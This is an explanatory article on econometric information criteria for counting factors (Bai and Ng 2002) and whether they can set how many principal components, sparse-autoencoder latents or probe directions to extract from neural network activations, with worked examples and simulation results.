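# Information criteria for the number of factors, and how many latent directions to extract from neural network activations

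## What is being counted when directions are extracted from activations?

A factor model is a statistical model that explains the joint movement of many observed variables by a few unobserved ones, called factors. Economists fit such models to large tables of data, such as the monthly returns of hundreds of shares or a country's output, employment and price series. They have to decide how many factors to keep. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, noted that researchers often assumed this number, and proposed criteria that estimate it from the data. Each criterion adds a measure of misfit to a penalty that grows with the number of factors, and the researcher chooses the number of factors that gives the lowest total.

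Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks, face a seemingly similar choice of how many directions to extract from a network's activations. The activations at any moment form a long list of numbers, and much of the field's work consists of finding directions in the space of those lists that match something a person can name, such as French text or the refusal of a request. Principal components, sparse autoencoders and linear probes all yield such directions, and the choice arises with each of them. Whether econometric criteria can help depends on what is being counted, which differs between methods.

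### The activation matrix

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer produces an activation vector of N numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer takes a running vector called the residual stream as input and adds its own output to it. Each model's architecture fixes N, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of six models in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), and 2,560 for the Gemma 3 4B model in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026).

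To study a layer, researchers run text through the model, record the layer's vector at T tokens, and stack the vectors as rows of a T × N activation matrix. They choose T. The matrices in *ICA Lens* (2026) hold one million residual-stream vectors per model, from randomly sampled token positions. Other studies keep only the last token of each prompt, so T is the number of prompts. Activation matrices can also come from inputs other than text. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes one from the chess program AlphaZero with 640,000 rows (10,000 positions times 64 squares) and 256 columns.

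A direction in this space is a list of N weights, scaled so that their squares sum to one. Multiplying each entry of an activation vector by the corresponding weight and adding the products gives the projection, a single number that measures how far the vector extends in that direction.

### The factor model and its match to a network

Bai and Ng write the factor model as

X = F Λ′ + e

where X is the T by N table of data, F is a T by r table of factors, Λ is an N by r table of loadings (the prime turns it on its side) and e is a T by N table of remainders. The number r is the true number of factors. For a single entry of the table, the equation means that the value in column i at time t is a weighted sum of the r factors at time t, with weights particular to column i, plus something left over. Economists call the leftover part the idiosyncratic component.

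| Part of the model | In a table of share returns | In an activation matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Row t | A month | A token |
| Column i | A share | A coordinate of the activation vector |
| Factor | An influence on the whole market, such as interest rates | An influence that moves many coordinates together |
| Loading | How strongly a share responds to it | How strongly a coordinate responds to it |
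| Idiosyncratic component | News about one company | Whatever the common influences leave unexplained |

Loadings connect factor models to interpretability because each factor's N loadings, one for each column, form a vector that is a direction in activation space.

Bai and Ng assume that each factor contributes nontrivially to the variance of the whole table, however many columns the table has. An influence that moves only three of 4,096 coordinates is therefore not a factor in this sense, even if it interests the person studying the network. They also allow the idiosyncratic parts of different columns to correlate, but only weakly.

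### Principal components and eigenvalues

F and Λ are unobserved, so Bai and Ng estimate both by principal components. For example, a two-column table might hold the activations of four tokens, (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each column has mean 0 and variance 5, and the covariance between the columns is 4. Along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the four projections are 4.24, −4.24, 0 and 0, and their variance is 9. Along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2, the variance is 1.

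The diagonal is the direction with the most variance, so it is the first principal component, and the perpendicular is the second. Their variances, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. They add up to 10, the total variance of the two columns, so the first component accounts for 90% of it. A researcher who keeps only the first component replaces each pair of numbers with a single number and loses the small difference between the columns.

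Each further component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The number of components cannot exceed the number of columns, N, or the number of rows, T, whichever is smaller. A strong common factor produces an eigenvalue that grows with the number of columns. Suppose one factor of variance 1 enters every column with loading 1, and each column adds independent noise of variance 1. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is then N + 1, and all the others equal 1. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 5 when N = 4 and 4,097 when N = 4,096.

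Rotating the factors and rotating the loadings to compensate does not change the fit to the data, so Bai and Ng prove that the estimated factors approach a transformed version of the true ones. The data determine the r-dimensional subspace that the factors span. Because the choice of axes within that subspace is a convention, r is a count of dimensions and not of meaningful things.

In real activations, a few components often account for much of the variance. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, thirty components account for 40% to 90% of the variance across six models, after every row is scaled to length one. At the lower end of that range, most of the variance lies outside the thirty, and the share of variance cannot separate structure from noise in what remains. A common way to get a count is to fix a share in advance and take as many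 components as it requires, so the count depends on the share chosen. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses a count obtained this way as the effective dimension of the residual stream.

### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and probes

Principal component analysis and factor analysis return at most N directions, but many interpretability researchers think that networks use more. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. A feature here is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this is a comma". *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighboring features are active at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their directions, and projecting it onto either one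 gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is called interference, and it equals the cosine of the 72-degree angle between the two directions. Interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for recovering such features. It is a small separate network that rebuilds each activation vector x from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the encoder as f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets low values to zero, and the decoder's reconstruction as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with a direction (a column of W_dec) and an activation on each input (an entry of f(x)). Training lowers the reconstruction error and penalizes the use of many latents.

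Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. The dictionary size M, or width, is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. He et al. trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the Qwen3 1.7B model, at L0 of 80 and 160. At an L0 of 80, a token activates on average about half a percent of the latents in the smaller dictionary. The Gemma SAE in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* has 16,384 latents for 2,560 coordinates, more than six times the maximum possible number of principal components.

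A linear probe starts with a property that somebody has already named. The researcher labels a set of inputs (true or false, singular or plural) and fits a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts the label. The weights give a direction. A successful probe shows that the property can be read off the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialized networks. Steering is a more direct test of whether the network uses the property, because the researcher adds a vector to the activation and observes the output. In Levine's example, which uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", a probe predicts that the subject is plural, while a steering vector raises the probability of "are" relative to "is". Below, "probe direction" means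 any direction chosen because it predicts or controls a named property.

### Three counts that come apart

An invented example, adapted from one by Shi and colleagues, shows how the counts differ. A layer has N = 4 coordinates. Each token comes from a French, German or Spanish text, with the three languages equally common, and the network represents each language by an activation of length 2 in its own direction. The three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane that is tilted so that it has a component along all four coordinates. Each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 0.1.

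The covariance matrix of these activations has eigenvalues 2.1, 2.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which correctly indicate two strong common factors. But the two corresponding principal components are perpendicular and the language directions are not, so at most one language direction can line up with a component.

An SAE with three latents lists the languages better. Projecting a French token onto the three directions gives about 2, −1 and −1. The encoder sets the negative values to zero, so only the French latent remains active. The dictionary has three entries and an L0 of 1.

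One direction is enough to tell whether a token is French. French tokens project to about 2 on it and all others to about −1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups.

| What is counted | Value in the example | Upper limit | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong common factors in the covariance | 2 | N | The data |
| Dictionary entries (M) | 3 | None | The researcher, before training |
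| Dimension of the subspace for "is this French?" | 1 | N | The property and the test for it |

Small changes to the example can change one count without changing another. If the network marked Italian by a fourth direction in the same plane, a dictionary would need four entries, but the number of factors would stay at two. If the researcher asked which of the three languages a token belongs to, the property would span the whole plane, so its dimension would rise to two. Properties in real networks can also need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues review work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles, each in a two-dimensional subspace. The researcher chooses M, so a dictionary trained on these activations with ten latents will have ten entries. Whether there is a true number for M to match is disputed.

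A direction that tracks a named property can account for little of the variance in a trained model's activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe direction for truth accounted for between 0.5% and 1% of the activation variance on three tasks, at one layer, while the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it accounted for 28% to 36%. On two other tasks, the truth direction accounted for 17% and 14%, and on the second of these it exceeded every perpendicular direction. A ranking by variance may therefore put the direction a researcher cares about near the top or far down, depending on the inputs.

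### What goes wrong with too few or too many

Extracting too few directions merges distinct features or misses some entirely. On the three tasks just mentioned, keeping only the top component would have discarded nearly everything the truth probe uses. In an SAE with too few latents, some are typically too general. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation where a large one has a separate latent for commas. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this effect of width.

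Extracting too many directions is harder to notice, because every method returns as many as the researcher requests. Even pure noise has principal components, and some look much more important than others. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) applies the Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem about large random matrices, to activations. Under this law, if a table of 1,000 rows and 250 columns contained only independent noise of variance 1, for example, the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix would range from about 0.25 to 2.25. The leading component would have about nine times the variance of the last, even though both were noise. Formal tests can also overcount. Bai and Ng cite earlier work in which a standard likelihood ratio test found more and more significant factors as columns were added, even though the true number was fixed.

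Oversized dictionaries have unused and duplicate latents. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) varied the dictionary size for a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. Across 28,626 patient episodes, 2% of latents were never active in a dictionary of 1,280, compared with 23.5% in a dictionary of 2,560. Agreement with clinically relevant data rose up to 1,280 latents (a score of 0.756, where 1 is perfect) and then fell to 0.700. But the main measure of faithfulness to the model's predictions peaked at 640, so the best size depends on the measure. He et al. found that, on the outputs of attention layers, their larger dictionary recovered the model's performance less stably than the smaller one. They suspect feature splitting, in which several narrow latents divide up one feature, so that counting latents counts the feature several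 times, but they did not test this explanation.

Choosing the wrong number of principal components matters less because, as Hänni and colleagues observe, asking for one more leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The choice matters more for methods such as non-negative matrix factorization, where changing the number of features can change all of them. The AlphaZero study that Hänni and colleagues describe used this method with 36 features, a number chosen after trying a range. SAE researchers also choose the number by trial. The 8,192 latents in *CADENCE* (2026), a study of heart recordings, came from a grid search that weighed explained variance against unused latents and interpretability.

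### Has anyone used Bai and Ng's criteria for this?

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that uses information criteria for the number of factors to choose the number of residual-stream directions, the width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the number of probe directions, though one may exist.

In *Factor Augmented Supervised Learning with Text Embeddings*, Luo, Han and Yu (2025) fit factor models to the vectors that language models produce for whole documents. They cite Bai and Ng and most of the later literature on counting factors, but their main model is nonlinear, and they argue that the number of factors becomes ambiguous in a nonlinear model. They treat the number as a setting of the architecture and choose it by model selection.

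Ettori uses a related rule to compress models, keeping the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the noise edge, the largest eigenvalue that a pure-noise matrix of the same shape would produce. The method removed 81% of the parameters of the language model BERT-base, and average accuracy rose slightly after retraining. The cutoff is still adjustable, because it depends on an estimate of the noise variance that starts from a chosen quantile of the eigenvalues. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models toward a chosen language, sets the number of steering directions using the ratio between successive singular values (the square roots of eigenvalues, up to scale), stability under resampling and a cap. For dictionaries, the closest thing to a formal criterion is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the data with the help of the model. *Interpretability as Compression* proposes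 it as a standard for judging SAEs.

Finance researchers who work with language-model representations cite the 2002 paper, for example in *Portfolio Risk Bounds without Cross-Asset Return Covariances* (2026). If anyone has already applied the 2002 paper's criteria directly to a network's activations, that literature is a likely place to find the work.

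## How do Bai and Ng's criteria decide how many factors to keep?

Adding a factor never makes a model fit worse, so a researcher who judged by fit alone would keep as many factors as the table allows. Bai and Ng's criteria therefore add a penalty for each factor, and most of their theory concerns how large that penalty should be for a table with N columns and T rows.

### From residual variance to six criteria

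The measure of misfit is the average squared residual. For each candidate number k, the researcher estimates k factors by principal components, subtracts the part of every entry that they explain, squares what remains and averages over the whole table:

V(k) = (1/NT) Σ (X_it − λ_i′F_t)²

Here X_it is the entry in row t and column i, F_t holds the k factor values for that row, λ_i holds the k loadings for that column, and the sum runs over all rows and columns.

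When every column has mean zero, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are enough to compute V(k). The first k components account for the k largest eigenvalues, so the variance that remains is the sum of the others. With the eigenvalues in descending order as μ_1, μ_2 and so on,

V(k) = (μ_(k+1) + μ_(k+2) + … + μ_N) / N

For the earlier two-column table, whose eigenvalues are 9 and 1, V(0) = 5, V(1) = 0.5 and V(2) = 0. V(k) falls with each component and reaches zero when k equals the number of columns.

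Bai and Ng add a penalty to this quantity in two ways:

PCp(k) = V(k) + k σ̂² g(N, T)

ICp(k) = ln V(k) + k g(N, T)

The candidates for k run from 0 to a maximum, kmax, which the researcher chooses. The function g sets the penalty for each factor, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the PCp criteria, σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance, and Bai and Ng suggest using V(kmax). This estimate keeps the penalty in the same units as V(k), so multiplying the table by ten doesn't change the choice of k. The ICp criteria don't need this estimate, because rescaling the table adds the same constant to ln V(k) at every k.

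Each family has three members, which differ only in g. The last column of the table gives the penalty for a dataset with 100 columns and 200 rows.

| Criteria | Penalty per factor, g(N, T) | N = 100, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| PCp1, ICp1 | (N + T)/(NT) × ln(NT/(N + T)) | 0.0630 |
| PCp2, ICp2 | (N + T)/(NT) × ln(min(N, T)) | 0.0691 |
| PCp3, ICp3 | ln(min(N, T)) / min(N, T) | 0.0461 |

The fraction (N + T)/(NT) equals 1/N + 1/T, so it depends mostly on the shorter side of the table. ICp2 has the largest penalty of the three at every table size, so it never selects more factors than ICp1 or ICp3 on the same data.

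### The same criterion as a rule about eigenvalues

A penalty on a logarithm is hard to picture, but a little algebra turns ICp2 into a rule about shares of variance. Bai and Ng do not write it this way. ICp2 is lower at k than at k − 1 when

ln V(k) − ln V(k − 1) < −g

which is the same as V(k)/V(k − 1) < exp(−g). Moving from k − 1 factors to k removes one eigenvalue, μ_k, from the remaining variance, so V(k)/V(k − 1) equals 1 minus μ_k's share of the variance that remained after k − 1 factors. Factor k therefore lowers the criterion if

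μ_k / (μ_k + μ_(k+1) + … + μ_N) > 1 − exp(−g)

When the penalty g is small, the right-hand side is close to g. With a penalty of 0.0691, a factor must explain at least 6.67% of the variance that the earlier factors left unexplained.

The PCp criteria use a fixed cutoff instead of a share, so factor k lowers the criterion if μ_k exceeds N σ̂² g. Cavicchioli, Forni and colleagues (2016), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Estimators for the Number of Dynamic Factors*, credit the econometrician Alexei Onatski with observing that penalized criteria in general amount to counting the eigenvalues above a threshold.

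The share rule compares neighboring values of k, while the criterion is minimized over all k up to kmax. The two give the same count as long as the shares keep falling up to kmax. The shares usually fall at first, but they must eventually rise because the last eigenvalue always accounts for 100% of what is left.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a table has N = 100 columns and T = 200 rows. Each column has variance 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 100. The four largest are 20, 10, 7 and 4, and the other 96 add up to 59, an average of about 0.61. The largest of these 96 is 1.8, which is about the noise edge for independent noise with variance 0.61.

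Both penalties multiply (N + T)/(NT), which is 300/20,000 = 0.015, by a logarithm. ICp2 uses the log of the shorter side, ln 100 = 4.605, so its penalty is 0.015 × 4.605 = 0.0691. ICp1 uses the log of NT/(N + T), ln 66.7 = 4.200, so its penalty is 0.015 × 4.200 = 0.0630.

With no factors, V(k) is 100/100 = 1. The first factor removes 20 units and leaves 80/100 = 0.80, the second leaves 0.70, the third 0.63, the fourth 0.59 and the fifth 0.572. Each of the two criteria is the logarithm of V(k) plus k times its penalty.

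| k | μ_k | V(k) | ln V(k) | ICp2 | ICp1 | μ_k's share of remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 0.800 | −0.2231 | −0.1541 | −0.1601 | 20/100 = 20.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.700 | −0.3567 | −0.2185 | −0.2307 | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.630 | −0.4620 | **−0.2548** | −0.2730 | 7/70 = 10.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.590 | −0.5276 | −0.2513 | **−0.2757** | 4/63 = 6.35% |
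| 5 | 1.8 | 0.572 | −0.5586 | −0.2132 | −0.2436 | 1.8/59 = 3.05% |

ICp2 is lowest at three factors and ICp1 at four, because the fourth factor's share, 6.35%, is below ICp2's threshold of 1 − exp(−0.0691) = 6.67% but above ICp1's threshold of 6.11%. ICp3, whose threshold is 4.50%, would also keep four.

ICp2 drops the fourth factor even though its eigenvalue is more than twice the noise edge, and independent noise would almost never produce an eigenvalue that large. The criterion is conservative by design, which matters most when factors are weak.

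### What the theory guarantees

Bai and Ng prove that their criteria are consistent, meaning that the probability of selecting the true number of factors, r, tends to one as N and T both grow. They don't restrict how fast N grows relative to T, but they make four assumptions about the data.

Assumption A requires the factors' covariance matrix to converge as rows are added, and no factor may be a combination of the others. Assumption B requires every factor to matter to the table as a whole, so its average squared loading must stay above zero as columns are added.

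Assumption C limits the noise. Its variance may differ across rows and columns, and it may be weakly correlated across both. Roughly, the covariances between one column's noise and the noise in all the others must have a bounded sum, however many columns there are. Extreme values must also be rare enough for the eighth moment to be finite. Assumption D permits a weak relation between noise and factors. For example, the noise may be larger when the factors are large, as long as its direction is unrelated to them.

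Some of these conditions are stronger than they need to be. A factor with a lasting trend violates Assumption A, because its variance keeps growing with T. Ammon, Hartl and Tschernig (2026), in *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory*, prove that the criteria still find the total number of factors when some factors are persistent in this way, if the noise is not. In their application to monthly temperatures at 308 European weather stations, the criterion selected two factors, a warming trend that raised temperatures at nearly all the stations and a contrast between north and south. It selected only one when they replaced each temperature with its change since the previous month, a routine step with trending data, so the count can depend on how the researcher prepares the table.

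Given Assumptions A to D, the 2002 paper's Theorem 2 states two conditions on the penalty:

1. g(N, T) → 0 as N and T grow.
2. min(N, T) × g(N, T) → ∞ as N and T grow.

In words, the penalty must vanish, but more slowly than 1/min(N, T). Each condition rules out one kind of error.

The first condition, that the penalty shrinks to zero as the table grows, prevents undercounting. If k is smaller than r, the model omits a real factor. Since that factor contributes to the variance of the whole table, V(k) stays above V(r) by an amount that does not shrink as the table grows. The penalty will eventually be smaller than this gap, so the criterion will include the factor.

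The second prevents overcounting. If k is larger than r, the extra components fit only noise, and Bai and Ng show that they lower V by an amount of order 1/min(N, T). The Marchenko–Pastur law gives a more exact figure when the noise is independent with variance σ². The noise edge is then σ²(1 + √(N/T))², and dividing by N gives the reduction in V from one useless component:

σ² (1/√N + 1/√T)²

This lies between σ²/min(N, T) and four times that amount. The penalty must exceed it, and eventually will as N and T grow if it shrinks more slowly than 1/min(N, T). All three versions of g meet both conditions because they are roughly 1/min(N, T) multiplied by a logarithm that grows without limit.

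In the worked example, the square of the expression in brackets is (0.100 + 0.071)² = 0.029, and the ICp2 penalty of 0.0691 is more than twice as large. The square is at most 2(1/N + 1/T), so ICp2's penalty is larger whenever ln(min(N, T)) is above 2, which is true when min(N, T) is at least 8. This comparison applies only when the noise is independent and k is small relative to N and T.

Bai and Ng call the two conditions necessary in a limited sense. If a penalty violates either condition, the criterion fails for some factor model that satisfies Assumptions A to D, but the penalty may still work on many particular tables.

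### Why AIC and BIC fail when factors are estimated

Statisticians used penalized criteria long before 2002. The best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In their simplest forms, the penalty per factor is 2/T for AIC and ln(T)/T for BIC, each multiplied by the noise variance.

If the researcher could observe the factors, estimating the loadings would be an ordinary regression problem. An irrelevant factor would lower V by about σ²/T, because it would add one useless coefficient to each column's regression. The BIC penalty exceeds this reduction and becomes a larger multiple of it as the sample grows, so BIC finds r in large samples, whereas AIC may still choose too many factors.

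When the factors are estimated by principal components, even a useless factor lowers V by σ²(1/√N + 1/√T)², because it is the direction that best fits the noise. As T grows with N fixed, this reduction approaches σ²/N while the BIC penalty approaches zero, so BIC favors adding useless factors once T is large enough.

In Bai and Ng's simulations with 60 columns, 8,000 rows and a single true factor, the BIC based on T returned eight factors, the maximum allowed, in all 1,000 tables. ICp2 returned one factor every time. By the formulas above, the reduction from fitting noise in such a table is about 0.020, which is larger than the BIC penalty of 0.0011 but smaller than the ICp2 penalty of 0.069, all as multiples of the noise variance or its logarithmic equivalent.

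Activation matrices usually have many more rows than columns. For one million rows and 4,096 columns, the same formulas give a BIC penalty of 0.000014 and a reduction from fitting noise of 0.00028, so BIC would overcount even if everything beyond the true factors were independent noise. The ICp2 penalty is 0.0020, about 8.3 times an average eigenvalue's share of the total variance. Increasing the number of tokens from one million to ten million would lower this penalty by less than half a percent, so a researcher would need a model with more coordinates to make the threshold much finer.

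If the penalty is based on N instead of T, the problem occurs in wide tables instead. A BIC with penalty ln(N)/N works when T is much larger than N, where it has the same formula as PCp3. Bai and Ng also tried versions that count all k(N + T − k) parameters against all NT observations. The AIC version violates the second condition of Theorem 2. The BIC version, which they call BIC3, meets that condition but can violate the first when one side of the table is vastly longer than the other.

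Whether AIC and BIC are consistent depends on which dimensions grow, so their behavior in this setting may not carry over to others. *Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025) notes that when N is fixed and only the sample grows, AIC is typically inconsistent and BIC consistent. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that for consistency in such a setting, the differences between the models' penalties need only grow faster than log log n, where n is the sample size, while each penalty must grow more slowly than n. When the number of columns grows in proportion to the rows, a likelihood-based AIC can be consistent if the true factors' eigenvalues are large enough. *High dimensional PCA* (2020) replaces AIC's constant of 2 with a function of the ratio of columns to rows, which brings the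 required eigenvalue close to the smallest that can be distinguished from noise.

### How the criteria perform in simulations

Consistency describes how the criteria behave as tables grow without limit, so Bai and Ng also tested them on tables of realistic size. They drew factors, loadings and noise from normal distributions, and in the base case gave the noise the same variance as the common part. They standardized every column, set kmax to 8, and averaged the number of factors each criterion selected over 1,000 tables for each setting.

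| True r | Noise | N | T | ICp1 | ICp2 | PCp1 | PCp2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent, even | 100 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Independent, even | 100 | 40 | 4.88 | 4.68 | 4.99 | 4.98 |
| 5 | Independent, uneven | 100 | 40 | 4.09 | 3.37 | 4.96 | 4.86 |
| 5 | Independent, uneven | 1,000 | 60 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | Correlated | 100 | 40 | 6.43 | 5.52 | 7.54 | 6.92 |
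| 5 | Correlated | 100 | 8,000 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | Correlated | 8,000 | 100 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | Independent, even | 10 | 50 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

With one factor and well-behaved noise, a table of 100 by 40 is large enough. With five factors, each accounts for a smaller share of the variance, and ICp2 begins to miss some. Its average estimate fell from 4.68 to 3.37 when the noise variance was twice as high in even rows as in odd rows. That change also raised the average noise variance by half, so the unevenness is not the only cause. When the noise was uniform across rows but had twice the variance of the common part, ICp2 averaged only 3.61, even in a table of 100 by 100. The PCp criteria, whose penalties are effectively lower, came much closer to five when the noise was uneven.

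Correlated noise has the opposite effect and raises the count. In these simulations, half of each noise value carried over to the next row, and in tables of up to 200 columns about a tenth of the columns had correlated noise. All four criteria overcounted with 100 columns and 40 rows. Adding rows did not fix this. With 100 columns and 8,000 rows, every criterion reported settled on six factors instead of five, probably because the correlated columns produce a large eigenvalue of their own. More rows make the estimate of that eigenvalue more precise but do not shrink it. Adding columns did help, because the correlated group then made up a smaller part of the table. Activation matrices also have many rows and a fixed number of columns, so correlation between coordinates is a more serious concern for them than a shortage of data.

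BIC3 did better than the recommended criteria on some of these tables, with an average estimate of 5.00 at 100 by 8,000. Bai and Ng note that it can be useful when noise is correlated across columns, although it does not satisfy all the conditions of the theorem. But it severely undercounts factors in other cases, averaging 3.05 on a 100 by 40 table with five factors and independent noise.

In the last row of the table, where the data had only ten columns, every PCp and ICp criterion returned the maximum of eight factors, although there was only one true factor. The eigenvalue rule helps explain this. At N = 10 and T = 50, the ICp2 penalty is 0.276, so adding a factor improves ICp2 only if it explains more than 24.1% of the remaining variance. The eighth component is the largest of the last three, so it explains at least 33%, and the seventh is the largest of the last four, so it explains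 at least 25%. ICp2 must therefore rank eight factors above seven and seven above six, whatever the data. Bai and Ng found that the estimates were precise when both dimensions of the data were at least 40, and they recommend PCp1, PCp2, ICp1 and ICp2.

Bai and Ng also applied these four criteria to the monthly returns of 4,883 American shares over the 60 months from 1994 to 1998. With kmax set to 15, all four selected two factors. Nobody knows the true number of factors in these returns, so the agreement doesn't show that two is correct.

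### The role of kmax

In the theory, kmax is a fixed number no smaller than r, with little guidance on how to choose it. Bai and Ng mention a rule from time-series analysis, eight times the fourth root of T/100, and suggest replacing T with min(N, T) until someone finds a better rule. For a table whose shorter side is 4,096, this gives 16 or 20, depending on whether one rounds down before or after multiplying by eight. A researcher who expects dozens of factors in a network's activations would have to set kmax higher.

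The choice of kmax affects PCp directly, because σ̂² is V(kmax). In the worked example, kmax = 4 gives σ̂² = 0.59, and the PCp2 cutoff for an eigenvalue is 100 × 0.59 × 0.0691 = 4.08. The fourth eigenvalue is 4, so PCp2 selects three factors. With kmax = 8 on the same data, σ̂² is at most 0.565 and the cutoff is at most 3.91, so PCp2 selects four.

V(kmax) also tends to underestimate the noise, because the components beyond r remove the largest noise eigenvalues, leaving only the smaller ones to average. *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis* (2013) corrects the bias that arises in large tables and repeats the PCp simulations for every table size in the 2002 paper. The correction improved results in most settings but not all. In *Determining the number of factors in a large-dimensional generalised factor model*, Wang and Jiang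 (2022) extend the correction to noise with unequal variances. They report estimates much closer to the truth at N = 10 and T = 50, where the original criteria fail.

ICp doesn't use σ̂², but it still needs an upper limit on the number of factors. If kmax equals the number of columns in a tall table, V(kmax) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so every ICp criterion selects kmax. The criteria can also fail when kmax is well below the number of columns. *A Robust Criterion for Determining the Number of Static Factors* (Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso, 2007) describes a set of 89 share-return series for which the criteria selected kmax whenever it was set high. With a low kmax, the ICp criteria indicated two factors and the PCp criteria between seven and fourteen. An estimate equal to kmax is therefore a sign that the criterion has not reached a minimum, and researchers should not report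 it as the number of factors.

### The arbitrary constant in the penalty

The theorem doesn't fix the size of the penalty, because if g satisfies the two conditions, so does any positive multiple c × g, such as 2g or g/10. All of these penalties give the true number of factors in an infinitely large table, but they can give very different numbers in a finite one. Hallin and Liska, in *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, observe that a penalty can meet the conditions and still be arbitrarily bad for a given N and T.

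The worked example shows how much the selected number of factors depends on c, the multiplier on the ICp2 penalty. With kmax at 8, the selected numbers are as follows.

| c | Factors selected |
|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.94 | 4 |
| 0.95 to 1.52 | 3 |
| 1.53 to 1.93 | 2 |
| 1.94 to 3.23 | 1 |
| Above 3.23 | 0 |

Bai and Ng's formula uses c = 1, which is close to the boundary between three factors and four. The consistency theorem gives no reason to prefer c = 1 to c = 0.9.

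Hallin and Liska choose c from the data. Their criterion counts common shocks that may reach different columns at different times, which is a more general problem than Bai and Ng's, but this way of choosing c works for both. The researcher repeats the count on a series of subsamples of increasing size, for many values of c. Every subsample gives the maximum count when c is close to zero and a count of zero when c is very large. In between, the count changes with the size of the subsample for some values of c and stays constant for others. For each c, the researcher computes the standard deviation of the counts across subsamples, then finds the intervals of c where it is zero. The first interval, next to c = 0, only reproduces the maximum, so the researcher takes the count from the second.

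In one of their simulated examples, a table of 150 series and 120 periods had two common shocks. The estimated number of shocks was stable at 19 for c between 0 and 0.02, at 2 between 0.17 and 0.54, at 1 between 0.63 and 0.93, and at 0 between 1 and 2. The second interval gives the correct answer. With the unadjusted penalty (c = 1), the estimate would have been zero.

Alessi and colleagues apply the same idea to the 2002 criteria. They multiply each of the six penalties by c, drop σ̂² from the PCp versions because c already sets the scale, and draw random subsets of the columns. They take the smallest c at which the count is stable across the subsets and below the maximum. In their illustration with five true factors, ICp2 gives four at c = 1, where the count still varies between subsets, and five at c = 0.6, where it is stable.

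Their wider simulations, which used seven kinds of data with up to 15 true factors, gave more mixed results. Choosing c from the data reduced the average error of the PCp criteria in six of the seven. It reduced the error of the ICp criteria in four, all with strong or correlated noise, and increased it in the other three. Both the original and the adjusted criteria became less reliable when there were more than five true factors. Five is a low number for a language model's activations, though the largest tables in these simulations had only 500 rows and 500 columns.

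Choosing c in this way also requires the researcher to decide how many subsamples to draw, how large they should be, which values of c to try and what counts as stable. Cavicchioli and colleagues object that the result is sensitive to the grid of subsamples and may depend on the order of the columns. Hallin and Liska try to reduce the dependence on order by shuffling the columns first. *On the determination of the number of factors using information criteria* (2017) argues that the procedure replaces one source of indeterminacy with several others, which most of the literature has overlooked. Cavicchioli and colleagues prefer rules based on ratios of successive eigenvalues, or of the differences between them, which have no penalty constant to choose.

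## What do the criteria miss when factors are weak?

The consistency theorem behind Bai and Ng's 2002 criteria assumes that every factor affects the table as a whole, however many columns the table has. Under that assumption, a wide gap should separate the eigenvalues of the real factors from the rest. *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models* (Onatski, 2007) found no such gap in a standard set of 148 American macroeconomic series. None of the first 20 eigenvalues was even 1.75 times as large as the next. Economists have since studied what happens when some factors are weak, and their results are relevant to any large table with many small influences.

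### Factor strength

If a factor has variance 1, the sum of its squared loadings over all columns is the variance it contributes to the table. If this sum grows in proportion to N^α as the number of columns N increases, α is the factor's strength. The 2002 theorem assumes α = 1, and a factor with a smaller α is weak. At α = 0 the sum stays bounded however many columns the table has, a case that *When can weak latent factors be statistically inferred?* (2024) calls super-weak.

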